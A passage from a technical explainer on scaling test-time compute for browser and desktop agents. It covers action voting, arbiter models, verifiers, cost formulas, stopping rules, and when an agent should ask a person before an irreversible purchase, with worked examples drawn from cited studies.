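Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) chose this approach for desktop agents in *GTA1* because clicks often have irreversible effects, which makes it impractical to try out whole sequences of actions first. At each step, a judge model picks one of the proposals. In *Beyond Binary* (2026), a critic model scores each proposal and the program carries out the highest-scoring one. Lee and colleagues start with a vote, which is simpler, and measure when it helps.

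### A vote by hand

A customer wants a flight with a checked bag. The agent has reached the page for a non-refundable $200 ticket, which doesn't mention baggage. The program asks the model ten times what to do next:

| Proposal | Votes |
|---|---|
| Click "Pay" | 4 |
| Search the site for "baggage allowance" | 3 |
| Search the site for "Baggage allowance?" | 2 |
| Search the site for "checked bag allowance" | 1 |

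If the program counts the proposals as written, "Pay" wins with four votes. But the three searches are the same action worded differently. Once the program merges them, searching wins six to four, and the agent looks up the baggage rules before spending any money.

Lee and colleagues use a separate model call to merge proposals. It compares only proposals of the same type aimed at the same part of the page, and leaves uncertain cases unmerged. They tested this on GoBrowse, a set of 341 fairly short web tasks. With eight proposals per step, merging raised the success rate from 83.3% to 84.5%. Without merging, sampling 32 proposals gave a lower success rate (80.1%) than sampling one (83.3%).

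### More votes stop helping

The main experiments used the open model gpt-oss-120b on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite and on 300 tasks from Online-Mind2Web. The table also gives the average number of tokens per task. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token.

| Proposals per step | WebArena-Lite | Tokens | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
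| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

On WebArena-Lite, most of the gain came from the first five proposals, and going from ten to twenty doubled the tokens without further gain. On Online-Mind2Web, the agent did worse with every increase in the number of proposals. Lee and colleagues ran each setting there only once, but a steady fall of 7.5 points over 300 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. They suspect that similar actions with different wording split the vote. The merging should have prevented much of that, so the cause remains unclear.

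Many of the extra proposals are duplicates. With ten proposals per step on WebArena-Lite, the leading action had more than 90% of the votes on about 42% of steps.

### Asking an arbiter

Voting doesn't take into account the reasons for each proposal, so Lee and colleagues tried an arbiter. They called the same model again with the page, the request, the earlier actions and the merged proposals, and had it pick one proposal. With five proposals per step, an arbiter raised the success rate on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4%, but on WebArena-Lite only from 42.4% to 42.8%.

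The arbiter sometimes overrules a correct majority. In one task, the agent had to find "Meat Substitutes" in an online grocery shop. Nine of ten proposals were to scroll down, which would have revealed the category. The arbiter chose the tenth, a click on "Pantry Staples", and the agent failed the task.

Across 495 runs, the agent succeeded 46.9% of the time when the arbiter never overruled a clear majority, 36.6% when it did so once, and 29.6% when it did so at least twice. Some of this difference may come from task length, since a long task gives the arbiter more chances to overrule a vote and is usually harder. But a direct comparison with voting also suggests that overruling clear majorities hurts performance. The arbiter did 4.4 points worse than voting on tasks where the proposals mostly agreed, and four to six points better where they did not.

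### Using the arbiter only for close votes

Lee and colleagues measure disagreement in two ways. If $p(a)$ is action $a$'s share of the votes, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_a p(a) \ln p(a)$$

It is zero when all the proposals agree, and it rises as the votes spread out. The margin is the gap between the two leading actions:

$$\Delta = p(a^{(1)}) - p(a^{(2)})$$

The six-to-four vote on the ticket page has an entropy of $-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) = 0.67$ and a margin of 0.2. The nine-to-one vote in the grocery shop has an entropy of 0.33 and a margin of 0.8.

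Their adaptive rule, CATTS, sends a step to the arbiter only if $H$ (or, in a second version, $1 - \Delta$) is above a threshold. Otherwise the program carries out the winner of the vote. With a threshold of 0.5, both versions would send the ticket vote to the arbiter but not the grocery vote.

| Method, with five proposals per step | WebArena-Lite | Tokens | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
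| Vote | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| One arbiter at every step | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
| Ten arbiters at every step, who vote | 44.6% | 899,000 | 30.7% | 2.1 million |
| CATTS, using entropy | 45.5% | 409,000 | 32.0% | 922,000 |
| CATTS, using the margin | 47.9% | 405,000 | 30.0% | 906,000 |

CATTS makes as many proposals per step as voting does and adds some arbiter calls, so it must have used fewer tokens on WebArena-Lite because its runs were shorter or its calls smaller. It used more than four times as many tokens as an agent that proposes one action per step, and scored about nine points higher on each benchmark.

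The best figures are probably somewhat too high, because Lee and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same tasks they report. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, CATTS scored 45.6% on WebArena-Lite, 2.4 points above the best result from voting. The threshold results also seem to come from single runs, since each corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 165, which an average of three runs usually wouldn't. At a threshold of 0.5, CATTS also beat voting when tested with two other models, by 1.8 points with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 6.1 points with Qwen3.5.

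These rules are the same for a purchase as for a search. The arbiter's instructions are to prefer actions that make concrete progress, are relevant and feasible, and don't repeat earlier failures. Whether an action can be undone is not one of the criteria, so on the ticket page the arbiter might well choose "Pay". The operator still has to hold payments for a separate check.

### When every proposal makes the same mistake

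If each proposal is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. Suppose instead that the model misreads 15% of requests, for example by taking "next Friday" to mean this Friday, and gets every proposal for those requests wrong. On the other 85%, each proposal is right 94% of the time. A single proposal is still right 80% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right only about 85% of the time.

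The vote also can't detect a misreading that all the proposals share. All five proposals agree on the wrong date, so the entropy is zero and CATTS skips the arbiter. The arbiter might not have caught the error either, because it is the same model reading the same request. Disagreement among the proposals is still a good reason to check further or ask the customer.

Using several different models as judges doesn't remove the problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, each marked by eight judge models. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the judges.

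### Choosing among finished attempts

A verifier that chooses among attempts completed in a practice copy can judge their results, such as the final order, instead of predicting where a click will lead.

In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) had agents make several attempts at each of 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. For each action, a model compares the screenshots from before and after and writes down what changed. A judge model then reads these accounts side by side and picks one attempt. With ten attempts by GPT-5, the success rate rose from 62.6% to 69.9%. With five attempts each by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, it was 72.6%.

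With the weaker GPT-5 Mini, a single attempt succeeded 49.8% of the time. Choosing among ten attempts by scoring each one separately raised the success rate to only 50.4%, while comparing them with each other raised it to 60.2%.

The judge still missed many good attempts. When GPT-5 made four attempts per task, at least one was right on 74.7% of tasks, but the judge's choice was right on 66.5%. Using attempts from four different models raised the share of tasks with at least one right attempt to 80.5%, but the share where the judge chose a right one rose only to 68.4%.

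On the 159 tasks where the ten GPT-5 attempts included both successes and failures, the judge chose a successful one 78.4% of the time according to the benchmark's automatic check. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues inspected the apparent errors by hand and raised the figure to 92.8%, because the automatic check rejects some valid solutions. They report no similar inspection of the choices that had passed, so the correction could only raise the figure. Most of the remaining errors came from wrong descriptions of the screen. One description missed a minus sign, a mistake that on a refund page could make a credit look like a charge.

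With a better selector, an agent can be about as accurate with far fewer attempts. *TRACE* (2026) describes a trained selector for agents that look up answers to questions. It was right 43.3% of the time with eight attempts, while majority voting needed 64 attempts to reach 43.6%.

### What an imperfect verifier lets through

Suppose 80% of attempts in the practice copy are correct. The verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Of 100 attempts, it accepts 72 correct ones and 4 wrong ones, so the chance that an accepted attempt is correct is

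$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.72}{0.76} = 94.7\%$$

More attempts make it likelier that the verifier accepts something, but they don't change the 94.7%. Iyengar gives the formula for the chance of ending up with a correct attempt after $N$ tries:

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

Here $a = 0.72$ is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and $s = 0.76$ is the chance that it is accepted at all. If the operator buys the ticket from an accepted attempt, the live site behaves like the copy, and a wrong ticket costs $200, the results are:

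| Attempts in the copy | Right ticket | Wrong ticket | No purchase | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 4.0% | 24.0% | $8.00 |
| 2 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 5.8% | $9.92 |
| 3 | 93.4% | 5.2% | 1.4% | $10.38 |
| 10 | 94.7% | 5.3% | 0.0% | $10.53 |

After three attempts, improving the verifier helps far more than making another attempt. If the verifier accepted only 10% of wrong attempts, an accepted attempt would be correct 97.3% of the time.

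With one attempt, the verifier lowers the chance of the right ticket from 80% to 72%, because it rejects some correct attempts. Iyengar found the same with coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, where filtering a single attempt lowered success from 32.5% to 25.1%. The benchmark scores a wrong fix the same as no fix. But a customer would probably prefer no ticket to a wrong one, and the verifier cuts the chance of a wrong ticket from 20% to 4%.

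Asking more judges helps only if it filters out wrong attempts more than correct ones. On the mathematics problems, replacing one judge with a majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change led judges to accept fewer wrong answers, and final accuracy rose by up to 4.8 points.

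### Why hard tasks do worse

The 94.7% holds for any number of attempts only if all tasks are equally hard. Suppose instead that the agent is right 95% of the time on four fifths of bookings and 20% of the time on the rest, which still averages 80%. An accepted attempt is then correct 98.8% of the time on an easy booking but only 52.9% of the time on a hard one, because many more of the attempts reaching the verifier are wrong.

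The verifier accepts most easy bookings on the first attempt, so the bookings that need a second or third attempt are mostly hard. An accepted first attempt is correct 94.7% of the time. A second attempt accepted after one rejection is correct 84% of the time, and a third accepted after two rejections is correct 67% of the time. An operator who keeps trying until the verifier accepts something would buy the wrong ticket for 10.3% of customers, about twice as many as when all tasks are equally hard.

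Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in short programming tasks. The benchmark's ordinary tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set showed which accepted programs were wrong. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one that passed the ordinary tests lost points, and giving up scored zero. When the penalty was four points, the best choice for all four models tested was to stop after at most five attempts, even though making more attempts did not itself lower the score. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all.

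By the same reasoning, if a wrong ticket does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the operator in the example should stop after two attempts, because an accepted third attempt is only twice as likely to be right as wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that, among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. If a weak model's accepted programs are right less often than a strong model's first try, no number of attempts will make the weak model as accurate as the strong one. The models in the study are old, but this limit follows from arithmetic and applies to newer models too.

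*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) derives how the limit depends on the verifier's errors and on how well the model's attempts cover the good answers. Iyengar reports that tests accept a larger share of a stronger model's wrong programs, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. He presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured a different quantity, the share of accepted programs that were wrong. Both findings can be true, because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs but its mistakes are harder to spot.

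An operator who changes models therefore has to measure the verifier again. Suppose a new model raises the share of correct attempts from 80% to 90%. If the verifier still accepts 20% of wrong attempts, an accepted attempt will be correct 97.6% of the time. If it now accepts 40% of them, the figure is 95.3%, only slightly higher than before the upgrade.

Iyengar's method, SPLIT, estimates these rates from a small set of tasks with known answers, then chooses how many attempts to make and how strict the verifier should be. In each of his tests, some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. An operator could collect the same data by running the agent on a practice copy and checking a sample of accepted and rejected attempts by hand, counting easy and hard tasks separately.

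### Repeating the chosen attempt on the live site

The attempt the verifier chose bought a ticket only in the practice copy. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues didn't face this problem, because the benchmark scores the chosen attempt on the machine where it ran. But they warn that their method needs every attempt to start from the same state, and that attempts can interfere with each other if they share an online account or a shopping cart.

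Having the agent do the whole task again on the live site throws away most of the benefit. The new run is a fresh attempt, and it is right 80% of the time, whatever the verifier accepted earlier. Replaying the recorded clicks keeps the chosen attempt, but it goes wrong when the live site differs from the copy:

| What has changed | What the replay does |
|---|---|
| The first flight in the list has sold out | Clicks the third flight, which used to be the fourth |
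| The fare has risen from $200 to $260 | Pays $260 |
| The fare no longer includes a bag | Buys a ticket without one |
| The basket already holds another ticket | Pays for both |

If a change like this affects 10% of bookings and the replay never detects it, the chance of a correct purchase falls from 94.7% to about 85%. If it affects around 16% of bookings, replaying would be no better than a fresh attempt.

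Carrying over the decisions instead of the clicks is safer. The program records the flight number, date, passenger, baggage and highest acceptable price from the chosen attempt. The agent finds that flight on the live site, and the program checks the order against this list just before payment. If the price is now $260, above the limit, the program stops, and the operator can update the copy and run the attempts again.

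## What extra attempts cost

An extra attempt uses model tokens, machine time and waiting time, and on a live site it may also buy another wrong ticket. An operator who adds these up can see which of them is worth cutting. The average cost of a task is

$$C = \frac{F}{n} + k\,(T + M) + wt + rh + qL$$

where:

- $F$ is the cost of building a practice copy, spread over $n$ tasks;
- $k$ is the average number of attempts, including the final run on the live site;
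- $T$ is the price of the tokens for one attempt, including any verifier, and $M$ is the price of its machines;
- $t$ is the waiting time in minutes, and $w$ is what a minute is worth;
- $r$ is the chance that a person reviews the task, and $h$ is what the review costs;
- $q$ is the average number of wrong irreversible actions, and $L$ is what each one costs.

### The price of one attempt

At each step, the agent sends the model the whole history of the attempt, so the model reads the same text many times. Developers offer a large discount for input that the model has recently read, which they keep in a cache. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, calculate the price of a model call as

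$$(I - R - W)\,p_I + R\,p_R + W\,p_W + O\,p_O$$

Here $I$ is all the input, $R$ is the part read from the cache, $W$ is the part written to it, $O$ is the output, and each $p$ is the price per token.

Suppose the ticket agent takes 20 steps. Its instructions and tool definitions take 7,000 tokens, and each step adds 3,000. These sizes are plausible, since Anthropic's *Pricing* lists about 6,600 tokens for its browser tool definitions and about 2,500 for an average web page. Over the whole attempt, the model reads 770,000 tokens, of which only 67,000 are new, and writes 10,000. With Claude Opus 5.5, the attempt costs $3.28 without caching. With caching, it costs $0.68: $0.34 for cache writes, $0.14 for cache reads and $0.20 for output.

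The table shows what the same token counts would cost with other models, using the standard prices from Anthropic, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. Prices are per million tokens.

| Model | New input | Cache write | Cache read | Output | Attempt without caching | Attempt with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $12.50 | $1.00 | $50 | $8.20 | $2.04 |
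| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $10 | $0.20 | $40 | $6.56 | $1.21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $5 | $0.20 | $20 | $3.28 | $0.68 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $3 | $0.15 | $15 | $2.46 | $0.46 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $10 | $1.64 | $0.34 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.125 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.08 | $0.02 |

From January 12, 2027, Google will charge $3.75 for Neon's cache writes, which will raise Neon's last figure to $0.51. Real bills will differ between models more than the table's figures do, because models divide text into tokens differently and need different numbers of steps.

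Anthropic's cheapest cache lasts five minutes. If the customer takes ten minutes to approve a purchase, the agent has to write its history to the cache again, which costs up to $0.34. Anthropic and OpenAI also halve their prices for requests that can wait, but an agent needs each reply before it can take the next step. The discount is more useful for a verifier that judges many finished attempts overnight.

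Renting a machine for each attempt costs very little. OpenAI charges $0.12 for 20 minutes of a container with 4 GB of memory, so a five-minute attempt costs about $0.03. Checkpoints add seconds of machine time, which costs less than a cent.

### The whole account for a ticket

The agent from the earlier example can either attempt the purchase once on the live site or make up to three attempts in a practice copy before buying on the live site. Each attempt takes five minutes, and each minute of waiting costs $0.10. As before, 80% of attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones. Each verifier call costs $0.05. The agent stops as soon as the verifier accepts an attempt, so it makes 1.3 attempts in the copy on average.

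| Cost per task | One live attempt | Practice copy, then live |
|---|---|---|
| Model tokens | $0.68 | $1.62 |
| Machines | $0.03 | $0.07 |
| Waiting | $0.50 | $1.14 |
| Human review | – | – |
| Wrong tickets | $40.00 | $10.38 |
| Total | $41.21 | $13.21 |
| Customers with the right ticket | 80% | 93.4% |

Wrong tickets make up 97% of the first total and 79% of the second, so a cheaper model would hardly reduce either unless it also made fewer mistakes. The practice copy saves $28 per booking, so if it cost $5,000 to build, it would pay for itself after about 180 bookings. Paying a person $2 to check each purchase would replace the $10.38 with about $1.97, if that person caught every wrong ticket.

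For a task that can do no damage, such as looking up fares, the last cost does not apply. Using the practice copy then costs $2.83 per task, compared with $1.21 for one live attempt, and the operator has to decide whether the extra successes are worth the additional $1.62.

### What another success costs

The cost of an additional success is the extra cost divided by the extra success rate. Lee and colleagues' results for voting among proposed actions show how quickly it rises. These figures are for WebArena-Lite:

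| Change | Extra tokens per task | Extra successes per 100 tasks | Tokens per extra success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 proposals per step | 364,000 | 3.6 | 10 million |
| 5 to 10 proposals | 460,000 | 0.8 | 58 million |
| 10 to 20 proposals | 880,000 | −0.2 | No gain |
| 1 proposal to CATTS (margin version) | 309,000 | 9.1 | 3.4 million |

Going straight from one proposal to ten uses 824,000 more tokens per task and yields 4.4 more successes per hundred tasks, or about 19 million tokens per extra success. The estimate of 58 million tokens per extra success is very uncertain because it rests on a gain of about one task in 165. The figure for CATTS, which calls an arbiter only for close votes, is probably too low because its threshold was chosen on the same tasks used to test it. On Online-Mind2Web, voting with more proposals lowered the success rate, so the additional tokens produced no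 extra successes.

Most of these tokens are input. At Opus 5.5's prices, 19 million input tokens cost about $75 if they are all new, but less than $4 if they all come from the cache. Caching works well with sampling because every proposal at a step starts from the same page and history. For the ticket agent, nine more proposals per step would add $29.52 per task without caching and about $3.19 with it. To get the discount, the program should send one request first and the other nine once the cache is ready. If it sends all ten together, each may cost the full price.

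### Where the time goes

Gu and colleagues timed three agents on replica sites, all using GPT-4o:

| Site | Reactive agent | WebDreamer (simulation) | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifieds | 68 s | 184 s | 749 s |
| Forum | 84 s | 234 s | 972 s |
| Shopping | 88 s | 179 s | 786 s |

On the shopping site, the reactive agent and WebDreamer both averaged 4.5 actions per task, so WebDreamer spent its extra 92 seconds on predicting and scoring, about 20 seconds per action. Tree search averaged 11.4 actions, which would have taken about 222 seconds at the reactive agent's pace. It spent the other nine minutes or so comparing proposals, scoring pages, resetting the site and replaying earlier steps.

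Some of this work can run in parallel. The model can generate all the proposals for a step at once, then predict all their results at once. If a program scores a page 20 times and averages the results, it can send all 20 requests together. Real actions on one copy of a site, including replayed ones, have to happen in order because each click depends on the page before it. A search could explore several branches at once with several copies of the site, but this would require more machines.

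Whole attempts can also run in parallel, but this saves the ticket agent's customers little time. Three attempts in three copies take five minutes, while attempts in sequence take 6.5 minutes on average because most customers need only one. Running in parallel therefore saves 1.5 minutes, worth $0.15, and costs $1.29 more. It makes sense for a customer in a hurry, or if the verifier judges better when it can compare several attempts. Anthropic also sells a fast mode for Opus 5.5, at twice the price for up to 2.5 times the output speed. For the ticket agent, that would cost another $0.68 and save at most three minutes, worth $0.30.

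### Parallel agent teams

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested whether agents should work together instead of making separate attempts (*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, 2026). Each team of ten agents shared a forum where they posted what they had tried and how it scored. Several teams worked independently, and a verifier kept the best result. The 12 tasks included speeding up programs for graphics processors, proving theorems and locating the source of groundwater pollution. On most tasks, each agent worked for 12 hours.

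When Wang and colleagues ran 100 agents on the small open model Qwen3.8-27B, ten teams of ten scored 27% higher on average than the best of 100 separate agents, and did better on 10 of the 12 tasks. Much of that gain comes from one theorem-proving task where the score nearly tripled, and without it the average gain is about 12%. On the four tasks where they also tried a single team of 100, the ten small teams scored 8% to 30% higher than the large one.

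They explain this with a simple model. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $N$ independent samples is

$$\mu + \sigma a_N$$

where $a_N$ is 0 for one sample, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. A hundred separate agents get the full 2.51 but start from a low mean. On one machine-learning task, a single agent averaged 52.1 points and a team of ten averaged 79.0, so ten teams easily made up for the smaller number of samples. One big team is a single sample, so it gains nothing from luck. The formula predicted which method would win on 9 of the 12 tasks.

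They also compared the small model's teams with a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at equal dollar cost. They ran the small model on their own processors and priced each agent's share at $18.16 on most tasks, so a team of ten cost about $182, roughly as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. With a budget equal to the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, the small model's teams scored higher on four of eight tasks. On the theorem-proving task, for example, eight teams reached 52.0 points against 47.9. Pricing the small model by tokens instead of processor time raises the count to six of eight. The comparison leaves out the cost of the machines that score the attempts, and a team of ten needs more of those machines than one or two strong agents do.

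The method needs a verifier that can score every attempt, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best team without one would be a separate problem. Their verifiers measure things like a program's speed, so a higher score means a better result. A ticket, however, is either right or wrong, and agents on a team that shares its findings may all misread "next Friday" in the same way.

Making a second attempt helped more than extending a single one. On the machine-learning task, agents averaged 52.0 points after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. The better of two independent 6-hour agents averaged 57.6, also using 12 hours in total.

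### Retries or a stronger model

More expensive agents are not reliably better. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. On a set of data-analysis tasks, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. More reasoning lowered accuracy more often than it raised it.

Srinivasan and Menzies reanalysed these results, including later additions to the leaderboard. For each benchmark, they ranked agents by price and kept only those that scored higher than every cheaper one. Of the 35 steps up to the next most expensive agent, 27 brought no statistically clear gain. On a set of 48 software bugs, the best run cost $170.78 and fixed seven more bugs than a run costing $34.16. Even this gap was not statistically clear, because 48 tasks are too few to detect anything but large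 differences. The gap may well be real, in which case each extra bug fixed cost about $19.50.

They also found that caching had distorted some published costs. In the worst case, they recalculated the cost of a run as $41.76, down from the published $489.29. Operators comparing agents should therefore use token counts.

Testing every agent on every task is also expensive. A cheaper method runs all the candidates on a few tasks, drops the worse half, and repeats with the rest. In simulations on the software bugs, this usually found an affordable agent that was statistically indistinguishable from the best, for 6.6% of the cost of the full test. The simulations assumed the cost of each task was known in advance, and the saving was smaller when it was not.

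Whether to pay for a stronger model or for retries depends on what a failed attempt leaves behind. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists scores of 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 42.5% for Opus 5.5 on business workflows, and 89.3% and 87.2% on desktop tasks. If these tasks used as many tokens as the ticket example, Fable would cost $0.53 more per attempt, or about $6 per extra success on the workflows and $25 on the desktop tasks. But a higher price doesn't guarantee a higher score. Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the same input and output prices as Opus, scored 53.9% on the workflows.

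In a practice copy with a perfect verifier, the operator could use Opus and retry only the failures. Retrying the failed workflows once would add an average of $0.39 per task, and Opus would match Fable if about 16% of those retries succeeded. On the desktop tasks, the same share of retries would have to succeed, and they would add $0.09 per task. Agents often repeat their mistakes, so an operator would have to measure whether retries succeed that often.

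On a live site with non-refundable tickets, the stronger model is the better buy even if it is only slightly more accurate. If the two models booked flights as accurately as they handled desktop tasks, Fable would cost $0.53 more but save $4.20 per booking in wrong first purchases. A retry can't recover that money because the agent has already bought the wrong ticket. The leaderboard's costs leave out such losses, although Kapoor and colleagues found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card in a simulated airline.

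### When to stop

Before each new attempt in a practice copy, the operator can compare what it is likely to gain with what it is likely to lose. Let $g$ be the chance that the verifier accepts the next attempt and it is right, and $b$ the chance that the verifier accepts it and it is wrong. If a right ticket is worth $v$ more than no ticket, a wrong one costs $L$, and the attempt costs $c$, the agent should try again only if

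$$gv - bL > c$$

Both $g$ and $b$ must come from tasks where the verifier has already rejected the earlier attempts, since those tasks are harder than average. In the earlier mix of bookings, the agent is right 95% of the time on four fifths of them and 20% of the time on the rest. Let $v$ be $50 and $L$ be $200, and suppose an attempt costs about $2, including the wait and the live run that may follow.

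| Attempt | Accepted and right ($g$) | Accepted and wrong ($b$) | $gv - bL$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72% | 4% | $28.00 | Try |
| Second | 48% | 9% | $5.69 | Try |
| Third | 28% | 14% | −$13.86 | Stop |

The third attempt isn't worth making even if tokens are free, because the verifier accepts too many wrong tickets. If the airline offers free cancellation and somebody would notice the mistake in time, $L$ is close to zero. The third attempt is then worth about $14, and the agent should make it.

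When the verifier gives a score instead of a yes or no, Wang and colleagues' formula shows how fast the gains from adding agents shrink. On the machine-learning task, separate agents' scores had a standard deviation of 11.8 points. Going from 10 agents to 20 should add about 3.9 points for $182, or $47 per point. Going from 100 to 200 should add 2.8 points for $1,816, or about $650 per point. The operator should stop when the next point costs more than it is worth. A few trial runs are enough for a rough estimate of the standard deviation. However, the formula overestimates the gain from more agents when scores pile up near a ceiling.

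## Deciding whether to act, check further or ask a person

After any practice attempts, the booking agent still has to make one purchase on the live site. Before it pays, it can look for more information or ask the customer. Both take time or effort, and whether they are worth it depends on how likely a mistake is and how serious it would be.

### What a question is worth

As before, $p$ is the chance that the purchase is right and $L$ the loss from a wrong one. Let $c$ now be the cost of asking. If the answer always settles the matter, asking costs $c$, while acting unasked costs $(1-p)L$ on average. The agent should therefore act unasked only when

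$$(1-p)L < c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

With a $2 question, the threshold depends on the airline's terms:

| Ticket | Loss from a mistake | Act unasked only if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| $200, non-refundable | $200 | 99% |
| $200, with a $60 cancellation fee | $60 | 96.7% |
| $200, free to cancel, with $3 worth of effort | $3 | 33% |

The last two rows assume that somebody notices the mistake in time to cancel. For the non-refundable ticket, the agent in the running example should ask a person. It is right 80% of the time, and even a purchase that passed the verifier in the practice copy has a 94.7% chance of being right, which is below the 99% needed.

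Checking further costs less than asking the customer but removes less uncertainty. Suppose that reading the fare conditions costs a few cents and reveals half of the wrong tickets. If the agent finds nothing wrong, the chance that the ticket is right rises from 80% to 89%, which is still too low to act without asking. A check could replace the question only if it caught about 96% of wrong tickets. A weaker check is still useful before asking, because the agent can fix the errors it finds and show the customer a better proposal.

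### The value of waiting

Economists have studied the related choice between committing now and deciding later, and *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) summarises two classic results. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the ability to choose differently as new information arrives has value. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck (1994) compared an irreversible commitment to using up a financial option. Committing gives up the chance to decide later, so it should require a stronger justification.

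Suppose a customer needs the flight only if a meeting goes ahead, and will find out tomorrow. The chance that it does is $q$. A useful ticket is worth $50 more than no ticket, and a useless one loses $200. By tomorrow the fare will have risen by $15. The two choices are worth, on average:

$$\text{buy now: } 50q - 200(1-q) \qquad \text{wait: } 35q$$

An agent that compares buying now with never buying would buy whenever $q$ is above 80%. If it also considers waiting, it should buy now only when $q$ is above 93%. If there is a 30% chance that the flight sells out overnight, that threshold falls to about 89%. If the airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours, the agent should buy now, because the customer can still cancel tomorrow.

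Maximising expected value can work for irreversible actions, as long as waiting is one of the choices. In the calculation above, waiting has the highest expected value. Li therefore goes too far in concluding that maximising expected value is the wrong approach to such actions.

### Learning when some mistakes are permanent

An agent could also learn from experience which actions are safe, but some mistakes would do too much harm. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees try every action and assume that the learner can recover from any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, dropped this assumption. They call an exploration plan $\delta$-safe if, whenever somebody stops it, the agent can get back to its starting point with probability at least $\delta$.

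An agent needs a plan that is sure to get it back, not just the knowledge that a way back exists. Suppose one of two roads leads home and the other is a dead end, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A way home exists, but no single plan is sure to find it. The agent can't rely on a list of safe places either, because an action may be safe once and dangerous when repeated.

Deciding whether a $\delta$-safe plan exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. It rules out some safe plans, but every plan it allows is safe if the agent's beliefs about its surroundings are accurate.

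In a test of the method, a simulated Mars rover could drive down steep slopes but not back up them. A rover exploring without restrictions soon got stuck in a crater. With a 98% safety level, the rover learned more than twice as much about the terrain as the unrestricted one, and with a 70% level, about eleven times as much.

To use the method with a web agent, operators need a model of how likely each click is to have each effect, which they rarely have for somebody else's site. The agent also can't use the method to decide when to buy a non-refundable ticket, because no plan returns it to the state before the purchase.

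An agent with no prior knowledge can't explore safely on its own. If one of two untried actions leads to lasting success and the other to lasting failure, and nothing distinguishes them, the agent can only guess. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) add a mentor who shows the agent what to do when asked. They assume that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent tries to keep its total chance of catastrophe close to the mentor's while asking less and less often.

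They first show that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. This is because there are too many kinds of situation, and asking about one reveals nothing about the others.

The second result assumes that the mentor's behaviour comes from a known family of rules that a standard algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent follows the algorithm's best guess, but asks the mentor at random now and then, and always asks when the guess is unlike anything the mentor did in a similar situation. Over time, the added risk and the share of decisions on which the agent asks fall to zero.

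But they fall very slowly. Ignoring constant factors, the proven limit on questions is still about 720,000 for an agent that makes a million decisions, each described by ten numbers. For the same agent, the limit on added risk is too loose to be useful. An actual agent might do much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extended the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards, in environments that nobody can reset. Both guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance, so they offer little assurance if the mentor approves actions without reviewing them.

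The assumption about similar situations can fail with a phrase like "next Friday". Two customers can say it on the same Wednesday and mean different dates. The second request looks familiar to the agent, so it doesn't ask which date the customer means.

### Trying every move from the same point

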